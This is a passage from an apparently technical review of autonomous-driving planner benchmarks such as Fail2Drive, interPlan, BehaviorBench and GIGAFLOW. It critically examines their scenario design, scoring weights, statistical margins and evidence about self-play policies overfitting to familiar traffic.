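The models performed better when they only had to brake for something that looked different. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when the vehicle that took the right of way at a junction was an ordinary car rather than an emergency vehicle. Both seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles take the right of way.

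SimLingo's rate of stop infractions rose from 6% to 33% when the stop signs were altered. This looks worse than it was, because SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counted as an infraction.

### What pairing controls for

Pairing avoids the problem that unseen roads may be easier or harder than the training roads. Apart from random variation between runs, only the introduced change can explain a difference in performance. *Fail2Drive* and *BLUE* both describe this as isolating the effect of the distribution shift.

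That claim is right for some classes but too strong for others, where the change also makes the task harder. When an animal replaces a pedestrian, the car still has to brake for something crossing the road. But a wall on an empty road requires the car to stop and wait, while the paired route only required it to follow the lane. All four behaviour classes add a task in this way. Three are paired with an ordinary road, and the fourth adds a crossing pedestrian to a construction site.

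The average drop of 53.6% for behaviour doesn't establish that models generalise worse to new behaviour than to new appearances, though they may. Part of the drop may occur because the new behaviour is harder, even for a model trained on it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model succeeds on every empty road and on 10% of blocked ones, but would succeed on 70% of blocked roads after training on them. The pairs would show a drop of 90 points, of which 60 would be due to unfamiliarity and 30 to the difficulty of stopping and waiting.

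Fail2Drive's toolbox could help separate the two effects, since it lets researchers create similar scenarios for training. A model trained on those scenarios would be a better reference than the benchmark's specially prepared rule-based planner.

The sample is also small for conclusions about individual classes, since a hundred pairs across 17 classes is only about six per class. Repeating a route with three random seeds doesn't add new situations. The low scores for the walls are convincing because all four models failed completely, but smaller differences within a class could depend on one or two routes.

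Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world, and they don't claim that the results transfer directly to real roads. It may not even be necessary, since a model could fail in CARLA because of something peculiar to the simulator.

### Difficult situations added to real recordings

interPlan starts from recordings of real traffic instead of an artificial town. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, took scenarios from nuPlan and added obstacles, pedestrians, traffic or a new destination. Planners in nuPlan receive exact positions for everything around them, so these tests leave out errors in perception.

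The usual nuPlan test set is Val14, which has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, each 15 seconds long. Hallgarten and colleagues checked whether it had enough hard cases that they didn't need to make their own. They looked at the 51 scenarios in which a strong rule-based planner scored below 60 out of 100. In 20 of these, the simulation was at fault, for example because the ego vehicle started off the road or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In eight more, the simulated drivers did something unrealistic, such as running a red light. In another 13, the planner made a basic error, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten were collisions, six with pedestrians and four at merges. None of the 51 scenarios required an interactive lane change.

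The researchers therefore built 80 scenarios by hand or with simple placement rules, ten for each of eight situations:

- a construction zone in the lane
- an accident site, where crashed vehicles block the way
- a pedestrian who steps into the road as the ego vehicle approaches
- a parked vehicle that the car can edge around
- a parked vehicle that it can pass only by using the oncoming lane
- required lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic, which count as three situations

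interPlan also adjusts nuPlan's score. The score now includes the share of required lane changes that the planner completes, and it drops to zero if the car gets stuck behind an obstacle. Planners may use the oncoming lane without a penalty at accident sites and in overtakes.

The original study tested its learned planners zero-shot after training on ordinary nuPlan data. That data may have included milder versions of some of the test situations, such as lane changes.

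### PDM-Closed and its missing manoeuvres

The strong rule-based planner is PDM-Closed, the core of the system that won the 2023 nuPlan competition. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built it from IDM. At each step, it works like this:

1. It takes the centreline of the lanes along its route.
2. It assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction.
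3. It uses IDM to make 15 candidate trajectories. These combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centreline, one metre to the left and one metre to the right.
4. It simulates how the car would follow each candidate for four seconds.
5. It scores the candidates for safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort, and picks the best.
6. If it expects even the best one to collide within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

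The formula in step 5 closely resembles nuPlan's score, so PDM-Closed comes close to optimising that score directly. In Dauner and colleagues' comparison on Val14 with reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92, plain IDM 77 and the best learned planner 72.

PDM-Closed can move one metre sideways, but it can't change lanes. Its original interPlan results show the consequences. The table also includes IDM combined with MOBIL, which can change lanes, and DTPP, a learned planner that tied for the best result among the learned planners:

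| Situation | PDM-Closed | IDM + MOBIL | DTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18 | 21 | 18 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 48 | 66 | 44 |
| Edging around a parked vehicle | 74 | 0 | 10 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 71 | 40 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 62 | 21 | 36 |
| Lane change, heavy traffic | 62 | 70 | 34 |
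| **All 80 scenarios** | **42** | **31** | **25** |

PDM-Closed scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios without completing any lane changes. It drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane, and failing to reach the target lane lowered only part of the weighted average. More than half of PDM-Closed's total score comes from these scenarios. IDM with MOBIL reached the target lane 52% of the time but averaged only 54, because it sometimes collided or left the road.

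PDM-Closed's low total is therefore partly due to its design. Hallgarten and colleagues had a language model choose a manoeuvre once a second, such as "merge left" or "overtake obstacle", while PDM-Closed handled the driving. With the small model Llama-7B, the score rose from 42 to 53. With GPT-3.5 it was 40, so the extra manoeuvres helped only when the language model chose them well.

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, argue that many supposedly hard scenarios just require better lane changing. Their rule-based planner searches for new paths at every step, considers neighbouring lanes and relaxes some traffic rules when the way is blocked. They report that it outperforms earlier rule-based planners on interPlan. Nobody trained the planner on interPlan's scenarios, but the benchmark had been public for almost two years, and the designers knew what kinds of situation the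 planner would face. The result is therefore better evidence of whether rules can solve these scenarios than of how rules cope with surprises.

### From Val14 to interPlan

For BehaviorBench in 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues compared planners on Val14 and interPlan with reactive traffic. The planners included PDM-Closed (PDM), the imitation-trained DiffusionPlanner, and a policy trained by self-play on nuPlan maps. A hybrid planner used PDM by default and switched to the self-play policy when all 15 of PDM's candidate trajectories scored zero.

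| Planner | Val14 | interPlan | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 92.13 | 41.68 | 50.45 | 55% |
| DiffusionPlanner | 82.80 | 25.76 | 57.04 | 69% |
| Self-play policy | 67.24 | 42.10 | 25.14 | 37% |
| Hybrid | 92.49 | 43.24 | 49.25 | 53% |

PDM's result agrees with the original 42. DiffusionPlanner lost the most by either measure. Distelzweig and colleagues see this as consistent with imitation-trained policies struggling in situations their training data didn't cover. That is plausible, but they give no component scores for DiffusionPlanner, so it isn't clear whether it crashed, got stuck or missed its lane changes.

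The self-play policy has the smallest gap, mostly because it did much worse than the others on Val14. Its collision measure was almost the same on both sets, at 91.46 and 90.00, but its average progress along the route fell from 92% to 70%.

These gaps reflect more than the added situations, because the two sets also use different recordings and slightly different scoring rules. Fail2Drive's results, by contrast, come from matched pairs. Each interPlan scenario is a modified nuPlan scenario, so researchers could make a similar paired comparison by also running a planner on the originals and scoring both versions by the same rules.

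### A near-tie between opposite ways of driving

The self-play policy beats PDM on interPlan by 0.42 points, and Distelzweig and colleagues describe it as surpassing PDM there. The component scores show how differently the two planners drive:

| Measure on interPlan (higher is better) | PDM | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 91.25 | 90.00 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 90.00 | 65.00 |
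| Making at least minimal progress | 81.25 | 81.25 |
| Progress along the route | 44.91 | 69.62 |
| Comfort | 93.75 | 11.25 |
| Staying on the road | 100 | 93.75 |
| Driving in the correct direction | 100 | 61.25 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | 100 | 94.55 |

PDM drives comfortably and obeys the rules, but covers less than half of the expected distance. The self-play policy gets much further, but it moves harshly and often drives against traffic, because its simple reward did not encourage comfort or following the lane direction.

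Some driving in the oncoming lane is necessary on interPlan, but that can't explain all the points the policy lost on direction. Its direction score is 38.75 points short of perfect, equivalent to complete failure in 31 of the 80 scenarios. Only the 20 overtaking and accident scenarios allow driving in the oncoming lane, so the equivalent of at least 11 complete failures must come from the other 60.

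The 0.42-point difference in total score is too small to show which planner is better. Each of the 80 scenarios can contribute at most 100/80 = 1.25 points to the average, so scoring 34 points more in a single scenario would produce that lead. The hybrid's lead of 1.14 points over the self-play policy is also less than one scenario can contribute. The self-play policy's lead of 16.3 points over DiffusionPlanner equals the maximum contribution of about 13 scenarios and is much harder to attribute to chance.

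According to its project page, interPlan (2024) has 335 scenarios, but its official set contains 80. BehaviorBench and *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) use the official set. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) and *G2DP* (2026) use all 335, so each scenario can contribute at most 0.30 points to a planner's average, less than in the official set. Scores from the two versions don't belong in the same ranking because the mix of situations may differ, which can change a planner's average.

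## Eight kinds of traffic for the same planners

interPlan changes the situation and leaves the other cars to a rule-based driver model. BehaviorBench's main test does the reverse. It keeps the road, the starting positions and the goal of each scenario, and changes the program that drives the other vehicles.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested five planners: plain IDM, PDM-Closed (PDM), SMART, a self-play policy trained with a simple reward, and a hybrid of PDM and the self-play policy. Each planner drove the ego vehicle through 2,000 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, once in each of eight kinds of traffic. IDM, SMART, copies of the self-play policy and log replay each provide one kind. A single reward-conditioned network provides the other four: its aggressive, normal and cautious styles, and a mixture of the three. That makes 80,000 drives of about nine seconds each.

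### Selecting the interactive scenarios

BehaviorBench was built partly out of concern that existing tests are too easy. On Val14, PDM beats learned planners such as CaRL, PlanTF and DTPP with just lane following and collision checks, so the test gives little information about how a planner negotiates with other drivers.

Half of BehaviorBench's scenarios are a random sample from Waymo's validation set. The other half are the 1,000 scenarios with the highest interactivity score, which depends on how people drove in the recording:

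| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's path (maximum at 4) | 0.30 |
| Time spent less than 3 s from a collision (maximum at 6 s) | 0.20 |
| Changes in acceleration, counting more when another vehicle is close | 0.15 |
| Changes in steering, counting more when another vehicle is close | 0.15 |
| Road users within 40 m at the start (maximum at 10) | 0.10 |
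| Distance to the goal (maximum at 100 m) | 0.10 |

The total is then halved if the ego vehicle can reach its goal without a turn or a lane change. Suppose the ego vehicle has to merge, crosses two other paths, spends 3 s close to a collision, starts with ten road users nearby and has 100 m to go. With half marks for acceleration and steering, the total is 0.60. With the same figures on a straight road and no lane change, it is 0.30.

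This rule matters for PDM, which can't change lanes. Distelzweig and colleagues criticize an older test set, Test14-Hard, as biased against PDM because it consists of the scenarios in which PDM did worst. They selected their own scenarios without using the planners' results, but favouring turns and lane changes probably introduces a milder form of the same bias. They say that strong performance on the interactive scenarios requires reasoning about other road users, but PDM may fail some of them only because it can't change lanes. Testing a planner that can change lanes but doesn't predict how others will respond would help to separate the two explanations, but BehaviorBench doesn't include one.

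### Only completed drives earn points

The score for one drive is three gates multiplied by a weighted average:

S = (no at-fault collision) × (stayed on the road) × (reached the goal) × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × centring)

Each gate is 0 or 1, and the three quality measures run from 0 to 1:

- **Comfort** starts at 1 and falls with each violation. Every tenth of a second, the car can commit up to three: accelerating or braking at more than 3 m/s², the same limit sideways, and changing its acceleration faster than 5 m/s³.
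- **Lane alignment** is the share of the time that the car points within 15° of the direction of the nearest lane.
- **Centring** falls from 1 to 0 as the average distance from the centre of the lane grows from zero to two metres.

Under the rules, the ego vehicle is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it. Contact from the side or from behind counts against it only if it was changing lanes. Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist always counts against it, even though they replay their recorded paths and can't react.

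These fault rules don't affect the composite score. Any collision, whoever caused it, ends the drive before the car reaches its goal, so the car scores zero. A car hit from behind therefore scores the same as one that causes a crash or one that waits until time runs out. Driving among copies of itself, the self-play policy reached the goal in 96.9% of drives with an average quality of 61.4, and multiplying the two gives its score of 59.5.

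A policy's most common failure can be running out of time. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the released BehaviorBench program to test a reward-conditioned self-play policy. On the interactive scenarios, the policy timed out in 23.1% of drives and caused a collision in 3.8%.

### Results in the eight kinds of traffic

These are the scores out of 100 on the interactive scenarios, with one column per planner:

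| Traffic | Self-play policy | PDM | SMART | IDM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.53 | 29.06 | 33.29 | 20.52 | 59.37 |
| IDM | 46.69 | 23.99 | 27.72 | 15.05 | 48.49 |
| SMART | 48.50 | 30.43 | 36.20 | 15.70 | 54.09 |
| Log replay | 38.81 | 20.60 | 37.65 | 12.13 | 41.66 |
| Aggressive | 58.44 | 33.98 | 34.86 | 19.62 | 63.97 |
| Normal | 54.05 | 29.55 | 33.20 | 19.24 | 61.07 |
| Cautious | 44.34 | 16.54 | 21.49 | 12.44 | 47.60 |
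| Mixture | 51.46 | 24.55 | 29.51 | 16.37 | 56.71 |

The self-play policy does best among its own copies and worst in log replay. SMART, which learned from human recordings, does best in log replay and second best among its own copies.

The five planners score highest on average in aggressive traffic (42.2) and lowest in cautious traffic (28.5). In the merging study by Valiente and colleagues, aggressive traffic caused the most trouble, but the two studies define both the traffic labels and success differently. Distelzweig and colleagues observe that cautious cars block the ego vehicle's way, which lowers scores because a late arrival scores zero.

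The simulator may add to this effect because it removes each car that reaches its goal, so faster traffic clears the road sooner. In a similar set-up, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that cars driven by plain self-play finished after 3.8 s on average, compared with 6.4 s for policies that had also learned from some human driving. Self-play traffic may therefore be easy partly because many of its cars are soon removed.

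IDM traffic is also not always easier for planners than SMART traffic. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025), which put SMART traffic into nuPlan, criticizes IDM drivers as passive because they ignore cars trying to enter their lane, which planners can exploit. On BehaviorBench's random scenarios, all five planners do score higher in IDM traffic than in SMART traffic, but on the interactive scenarios all five score lower. Whether a traffic model makes a test easy seems to depend on the scenarios.

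*nuPlan-R* (2025), another benchmark that replaces IDM with learned reactive traffic, reports that the change better shows the advantages of learned planners. BehaviorBench's results show no such clear pattern. On the interactive scenarios, switching from IDM to SMART traffic raised PDM's score by 6.4 points, the SMART planner's by 8.5 and the self-play policy's by only 1.8.

### Whether the score shows overfitting

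Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that policies trained by pure self-play overfit to the traffic they trained with. The fall from 59.53 among copies to 46.69 among IDM drivers seems to support this. But the other planners also did worse among IDM drivers, and except for the hybrid, which contains the self-play policy, none of them had trained with self-play traffic:

| Planner | Score, self-play traffic | Score, IDM traffic | Relative loss | At-fault collisions, self-play traffic | At-fault collisions, IDM traffic |
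|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.53 | 46.69 | 21.6% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| PDM | 29.06 | 23.99 | 17.4% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| SMART | 33.29 | 27.72 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| IDM | 20.52 | 15.05 | 26.7% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Hybrid | 59.37 | 48.49 | 18.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The self-play policy loses the most points, 12.8 against 5.1–5.6 for PDM, SMART and IDM, but it started from a much higher score, and its relative loss is unremarkable. The IDM planner loses the largest share of its score, although it is not trained and so cannot overfit, and the cars around it use the same formula.

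The share of drives that reach the goal followed a similar pattern, falling by 17% for both the self-play policy and SMART and by 19% for PDM. The rest of the self-play policy's loss comes mainly from worse lane alignment.

These differences could also be due to chance. Treating the two sets of 1,000 drives as independent gives PDM's relative loss of 17.4% a standard error of about six percentage points. The true standard error is probably lower because both sets use the same scenarios, but a four-point difference between two planners is still weak evidence.

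Wei and colleagues' results strengthen the case that self-play traffic is easier to drive in. Their reward-conditioned policy scored 66.84 among cars driven by the simple-reward self-play policy and 48.95 among IDM drivers, which is 26.8% lower. The policy had trained with copies of itself, not with the simple-reward policy, yet it scored higher among the simple-reward cars than among copies of itself driving in the normal style (60.64). Familiarity with the particular opponent therefore can't explain its higher score in simple-reward traffic, though the two kinds of self-play traffic may share some habits.

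All seven planners tested in *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) also scored lower when a learned adversary replaced the usual traffic, with the average falling from 70.2 to 67.5.

On the random scenarios, the self-play policy loses the largest share, 8.2%, compared with 6.3% for IDM, 4.7% for PDM and 0.6% for SMART. This is some evidence of overfitting, but the margin over IDM is small.

### What the collision rates add

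The argument for overfitting therefore depends on the at-fault collisions. The self-play policy caused a collision in 5 of 1,000 interactive scenarios when driving among copies of itself, the fewest of any planner in that traffic. It caused 40 among IDM drivers, more than twice as many as PDM or the IDM planner. If IDM traffic increased the danger equally for every planner, the self-play policy should have kept its advantage.

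Its collision rate is also lowest among copies of itself. The rate is 0.9% in aggressive traffic, 3–6% in SMART and the other reward-conditioned kinds, and 21.2% in log replay. The rates for PDM and the IDM planner are between 0.6% and 3.6% in all eight kinds of traffic.

SMART had trained with neither self-play nor IDM traffic, yet its rate rose from 3.5% in the first to 14.3% in the second, so a steep rise can happen without overfitting to self-play. The increase was a smaller multiple than the self-play policy's but much larger in percentage points. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that SMART is badly calibrated for drivers who yield, since it also collides often in cautious traffic.

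PDM and the IDM planner are also poor references for collisions, because they so often fail to reach their goals. In IDM traffic, PDM reached its goal in only 24.8% of the interactive scenarios, compared with 80.2% for the self-play policy. Per 100 completed drives, PDM caused 6.9 collisions and the self-play policy 5.0.

On the random scenarios, the two planners had similar collision rates. When the traffic changed from self-play to IDM, the self-play policy went from 3 collisions to 14 and PDM from 2 to 12. The collisions therefore suggest that the self-play policy depends on its copies' habits mainly in crowded scenes where it has to negotiate.

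A better test would be to train a second policy in IDM traffic and run both policies in both kinds of traffic. If each did best in the traffic it had trained with, a difference in difficulty between the two kinds of traffic could not explain the result. BehaviorBench's software already lets users choose the share of IDM or replayed cars in training.

Cornelisse and colleagues come close to such a test. They trained policies only in log replay, and these policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay tests. When copies of the same policy drove all the vehicles, which never happened in training, the rate was 0.8–1.2%. Policies trained in self-play are therefore not the only ones that depend on familiar traffic.

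### More practice and other remedies

Distelzweig and colleagues also tested whether longer training helps. They saved versions of two self-play policies during 10¹¹ agent steps of training and measured each version's at-fault collisions in the interactive scenarios. One policy was trained with the simple reward and the other with a complex reward that also covered comfort and lane-keeping.

With the simple reward, every saved version had a near-zero collision rate among self-play cars, but the rate among IDM drivers stayed about ten times higher. The gap was even larger with the complex reward, so it was not caused by the first reward being too simple.

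In these curves, the gap is already there in the early versions and persists, whereas in textbook overfitting, performance on new data gets worse while performance on the training data keeps improving. The policy may have soon learned to avoid its copies, after which self-play gave it few collisions to learn from. But the curves cover only one training run for each reward, and there is no policy trained in other traffic to compare against.

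Cornelisse and colleagues explain why self-play can go wrong in driving when it works well in chess. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strong strategy works against any opponent. But drivers have to coordinate, and many conventions can work as long as everyone shares them. Copies of a policy might, for instance, settle on always letting the car on the ramp go first. Merging would then be safe among the copies but dangerous among drivers who had never learned the convention.

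They address this by adding a small amount of human driving data. As in NOMAD, a penalty during self-play keeps the policy close to a network trained to imitate people. On 10,000 random Waymo scenarios with log replay, plain self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of drives. The rate fell to 0.7% with 30 minutes of human data and 0.6% with three hours. On 200 especially difficult scenarios, the policies trained with human data still caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of drives.

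BehaviorBench's self-play policy caused a collision in 9.5% of random scenarios with log replay, over four times the 2.1% that Cornelisse and colleagues measured for plain self-play. Both groups used the same simulator and Waymo's validation recordings. But their training, vehicle dynamics and rules for assigning fault differed, so BehaviorBench's figure may not be typical of self-play.

Human data may not always help, either. Wei and colleagues briefly trained their policy further with a similar penalty, and its score in log replay barely changed (55.68 before, 55.69 after).

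Practice on failures did help. The method rewinds a failed drive to an earlier moment and tries again in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. The policy learns to imitate a retry if it reaches the goal without causing new trouble for other vehicles, and does so again in a repeat run. With 1% more training steps, this raised the average score over all eight kinds of traffic from 58.5 to 66.6 and lowered the at-fault collision rate from 3.75% to 2.57%. It fixed 46% of the cases in which the original policy had run out of time, compared with 5% for the same amount of ordinary self-play.

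The ordinary self-play reduced at-fault collisions to 2.17% but left the score almost unchanged at 58.7. More self-play can therefore make a policy safer in unfamiliar traffic, at least with Wei and colleagues' training settings. GIGAFLOW, a much larger self-play project, varies the rewards throughout training to try to prevent the problem.

### Combining PDM with self-play

Distelzweig and colleagues' own remedy is the hybrid planner, which follows PDM unless all of PDM's candidate trajectories would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. When all of them fail this way, the planner in BehaviorBench simulates each of the self-play policy's eight most probable actions for one second, assuming other vehicles keep their current speed and direction. It scores the results with BehaviorBench's own formula and picks the action with the best score.

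The hybrid scores highest in all eight kinds of traffic on the random scenarios and in seven of the eight on the interactive ones. The exception is self-play traffic, where it is 0.16 points behind the self-play policy. On the interactive scenarios, the hybrid averages 54.1, compared with 50.2 for the self-play policy and 26.1 for PDM.

It also causes fewer collisions than the self-play policy in every kind of traffic except self-play. In IDM traffic, its collision rate is 0.5%, compared with 4.0% for the self-play policy. In log replay, its rate is still high, at 14.6%.

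The hybrid scored worse on the interactive scenarios when it simulated the self-play actions for much longer than a second. The researchers attribute this to its fixed predictions of other vehicles, which don't account for how those vehicles would react to the ego vehicle and so make it too timid in dense traffic. They tested these settings on the same scenarios they used to compare the planners, so tuning may account for a little of the hybrid's lead.

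### How the behaviour weights affect the ranking

The hybrid reaches its goal less often than the self-play policy in all eight kinds of traffic on the interactive scenarios. In IDM traffic, the rates are 66.7% for the hybrid and 80.2% for the self-play policy. The hybrid still leads because its completed drives are tidier.

Suppose a completed drive earned some points just for arriving and the rest for quality:

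S = (reached the goal) × [(1 − b) + b × quality]

The published score has b = 1. With b = 0, only arrival counts, and the self-play policy wins easily. In IDM traffic, the break-even value is:

80.2 − (80.2 − 46.69)b = 66.7 − (66.7 − 48.49)b

13.5 = 15.3b

b ≈ 0.88

The self-play policy ranks first if arriving is worth more than 12% of a perfect drive's points. This threshold can be calculated from the published averages for arrival and score, without data from individual scenarios.

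The weights also produce one of the benchmark's main findings. Distelzweig and colleagues report that, leaving the hybrid aside, the self-play policy is best on the interactive scenarios and PDM is best on the random ones. But even on the random scenarios, the self-play policy reaches its goal far more often. These are the figures for IDM traffic:

| Random scenarios, IDM traffic | Self-play policy | PDM |
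|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 92.2% | 67.7% |
| At-fault collisions | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Comfort | 26.5 | 89.3 |
| Lane alignment | 76.4 | 93.0 |
| Centring | 64.2 | 92.7 |
| Published score | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Estimated score without comfort | 66 | 63 |

In the last row, comfort has no weight and the ratio between alignment and centring stays at 5:3. The self-play policy then scores higher than PDM, and the same calculation reverses their order in the other seven kinds of traffic too. In IDM traffic, the two score equally when comfort has a weight of about 0.08, compared with the published 0.2.

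This row is only an estimate, because the published comfort, alignment and centring figures are averages over all drives, including failed ones, while the score uses only the quality of completed drives. With the original weights, the same method gives scores within two points of the published ones for these two planners. The estimated differences without comfort are all above three points, so the reversal is probably real, but confirming it would require per-scenario data.

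The self-play policy's lead over PDM on the interactive scenarios depends much less on the weight given to comfort than its lead over SMART in log replay does. In IDM traffic, PDM would match the policy only if comfort got nearly all the weight, whereas a comfort weight of around 0.4 would erase the lead over SMART.

Assertive driving also raises the score. When Wei and colleagues switched their original policy from the normal to the aggressive style, its average score on the interactive scenarios rose from 58.5 to 69.9. Its at-fault collision rate also rose, from 3.75% to 4.38%, but the gain from reaching the destination more often was much larger than the loss from the extra collisions.

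### Missing traffic lights and other limits

BehaviorBench has no working traffic lights or stop signs, so its results don't reflect a known difficulty for self-play. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) traced some failures of their self-play policies to traffic lights, where the policies had learned to exploit the reward.

The omission also makes the log-replay results hard to interpret. Replayed drivers stop and go as they did at the real lights, but the self-play policy gets no information about lights. It may enter a junction when the light was red and hit a car crossing on green. Some of its 21.2% at-fault rate could come from this, and some from the fact that replayed cars can't react, rather than from unfamiliar driving habits. SMART learned from recordings of drivers who obeyed the lights, which may be one reason it performs better.

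Every planner also gets the exact positions of all the vehicles around it, whereas on a real ramp a truck can block the view of the gap behind it.

Distelzweig and colleagues report no error bars because repeating the training would have taken too much compute. Sampling errors are fairly small with 1,000 scenarios per set, but the results can't show how much a second self-play policy trained the same way from a different random start would differ from the first.

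On the interactive scenarios, PDM left the road in 0.7–1.1% of drives in the first four kinds of traffic but in 4.7–7.0% in the four reward-conditioned kinds. This is odd because the IDM planner also follows the centre of the lane and shows no such increase. If the two groups of tests ran slightly different versions of PDM, comparisons between the groups would be less reliable, including those for the hybrid.

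Four of the eight kinds of traffic come from the same reward-conditioned network and a fifth comes from the simple self-play policy, so an average over all eight gives self-play drivers five eighths of the weight. Only SMART and log replay are based on recordings of people.

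## Self-play with randomised rewards

BehaviorBench's self-play policy trained with one simple reward, so every car it met in training was optimising for the same things. GIGAFLOW, a simulator from researchers at Apple, gives each car different reward weights and varies the maps and vehicles. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a policy with no human driving data. The paper reports that this one policy, without further training, beat the best specialist planners of the time on several benchmarks. This result is probably the strongest evidence so far that a driving policy can transfer without learning from people.

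### What GIGAFLOW varies

For each simulated world, the program works roughly like this:

1. It picks one of 128 maps, which are stretched, skewed or mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps.
2. It places between one and 150 road users at random and gives each a destination, with up to three waypoints on the way.
3. It draws a size for each road user, from 0.8 to 7 m long, as well as a top speed and a response to steering and throttle. The same policy therefore controls everything from a pedestrian to a small truck.
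4. It draws the weights in each road user's reward.
5. It randomises how long each traffic light stays red, yellow or green, and removes some lights. In a fifth of episodes there are none.
6. It makes a few drivers erratic. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason.

The reward increases when a car reaches waypoints, moves forward and stays near the lane centre. It decreases for collisions, leaving the road, harsh movements, reversing, driving against the lane direction and crossing the stop line at a red light. Some of the weights vary widely between cars. One of those for lane direction can be a hundred times larger for one car than for another, so a few cars will drive against traffic.

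### Many drivers in one network

The policy receives its own weights as an input, as in BehaviorBench's reward-conditioned traffic. Random weights alone would do much less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car on a ramp can push into a small gap or wait for a larger one. Pushing in gives 0.3 more reward for progress but causes a crash 10% of the time. If a crash subtracts w from the reward, the expected penalty is 0.1w, so pushing in has the higher expected reward when w is below 3. Suppose the simulator draws w evenly between 0 and 4. A network that receives w learns to push in when w is below 3 and to wait when it is above. Without w, the network can only learn which action has the higher average reward. Because w averages 2, that action is pushing in, so every car drives the same way.

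The policy driving each car is given that car's reward weights, but not the weights or destinations of other cars. It can't tell in advance whether another car on the highway will brake for it. It has to predict this from how the other car moves and allow for the prediction being wrong.

Sisask and colleagues, who followed GIGAFLOW's approach with a map of Tartu in Estonia, checked whether different reward weights produce different drivers. They drew each car's collision weight uniformly between 0 and 1. About half of all collisions involved a car with a weight below 0.1, although just under a fifth of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. The weight for leaving the road mattered less. Cars with very low weights left the road more often, but the weight made no difference above 0.25, which is three quarters of its range.

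Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran their policy with 200 random sets of reward weights and looked for the settings that best explained differences in its path. The preferred position within the lane explained the most, and the collision weight was not among the top six. Comparing paths picks up differences in position more readily than differences in timing, so the drivers may still have differed in assertiveness. But they may vary less in how they negotiate than the long list of weights suggests.

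### A trillion steps of practice

The full training run lasted a trillion steps of 0.3 seconds each, which is about 9,500 years of driving and 1.6 billion km. That is roughly 30 times as much driving as BehaviorBench's self-play policy had. The run took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the study's estimate of under $5 per million km, it cost less than $8,000.

Training is fast partly because the program discards about 80% of the simulated steps. Most simulated driving is uneventful, and the program learns only from steps in which the chosen action turned out notably better or worse than expected. In a shorter comparison, this filter more than doubled training speed. The version without it also levelled off at a much lower score on one CARLA benchmark.

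Further training improved how the cars merged in a test where an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. After a billion steps, the cars mostly avoided each other, but only those already on the right got through. After ten billion, cars from the left lane sometimes merged, and after a hundred billion, every car got through reliably. The same policy drove every car, so the test measures how well the policy merges with copies of itself.

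### Results on outside benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three families of benchmarks. The scores are out of 100:

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Best specialist | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 90 | CARLA's rule-based drivers |
| CARLA, LAV | 99 | 94 | CARLA's rule-based drivers |
| CARLA, Longest6 | 92 | 83 | CARLA's rule-based drivers |
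| nuPlan, Val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 | IDM |
| Waymo scenarios in the Waymax simulator | 99.2 | 94.3 | IDM on recorded paths |

Some of these wins are more impressive than others. The CARLA specialist is a hand-written expert that receives exact positions, as GIGAFLOW does, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, GIGAFLOW trained on altered CARLA maps, so those tests are weaker evidence about new roads than the nuPlan and Waymo tests, which used roads it had not seen. On Val14, its lead comes largely from greater progress along the route, and PDM-Closed's score of 92 had already shown that careful lane following is nearly enough to do well there. The Waymax specialist is a basic imitation policy from the simulator's 2023 study, and the composite Waymax score was introduced in the GIGAFLOW paper. It multiplies progress by the share of drives without a collision or road departure.

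Still, no specialist in the table did well on all three families, and few could run on all of them. The policy also had only 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymo scenarios, and the researchers judged just five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed most of the others to IDM cars swerving into the policy's car and to scenarios that started with a collision.

The study misleadingly describes the recorded scenarios as driving amidst human drivers. People determined where the other vehicles started and, in Waymax, which path they followed, but IDM controlled when they sped up and braked. The results show that the policy, trained among copies of itself, can also drive among several rule-based drivers, something plain self-play did poorly in BehaviorBench's crowded scenes. They leave open how people would respond to the policy.

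### Three million kilometres between incidents

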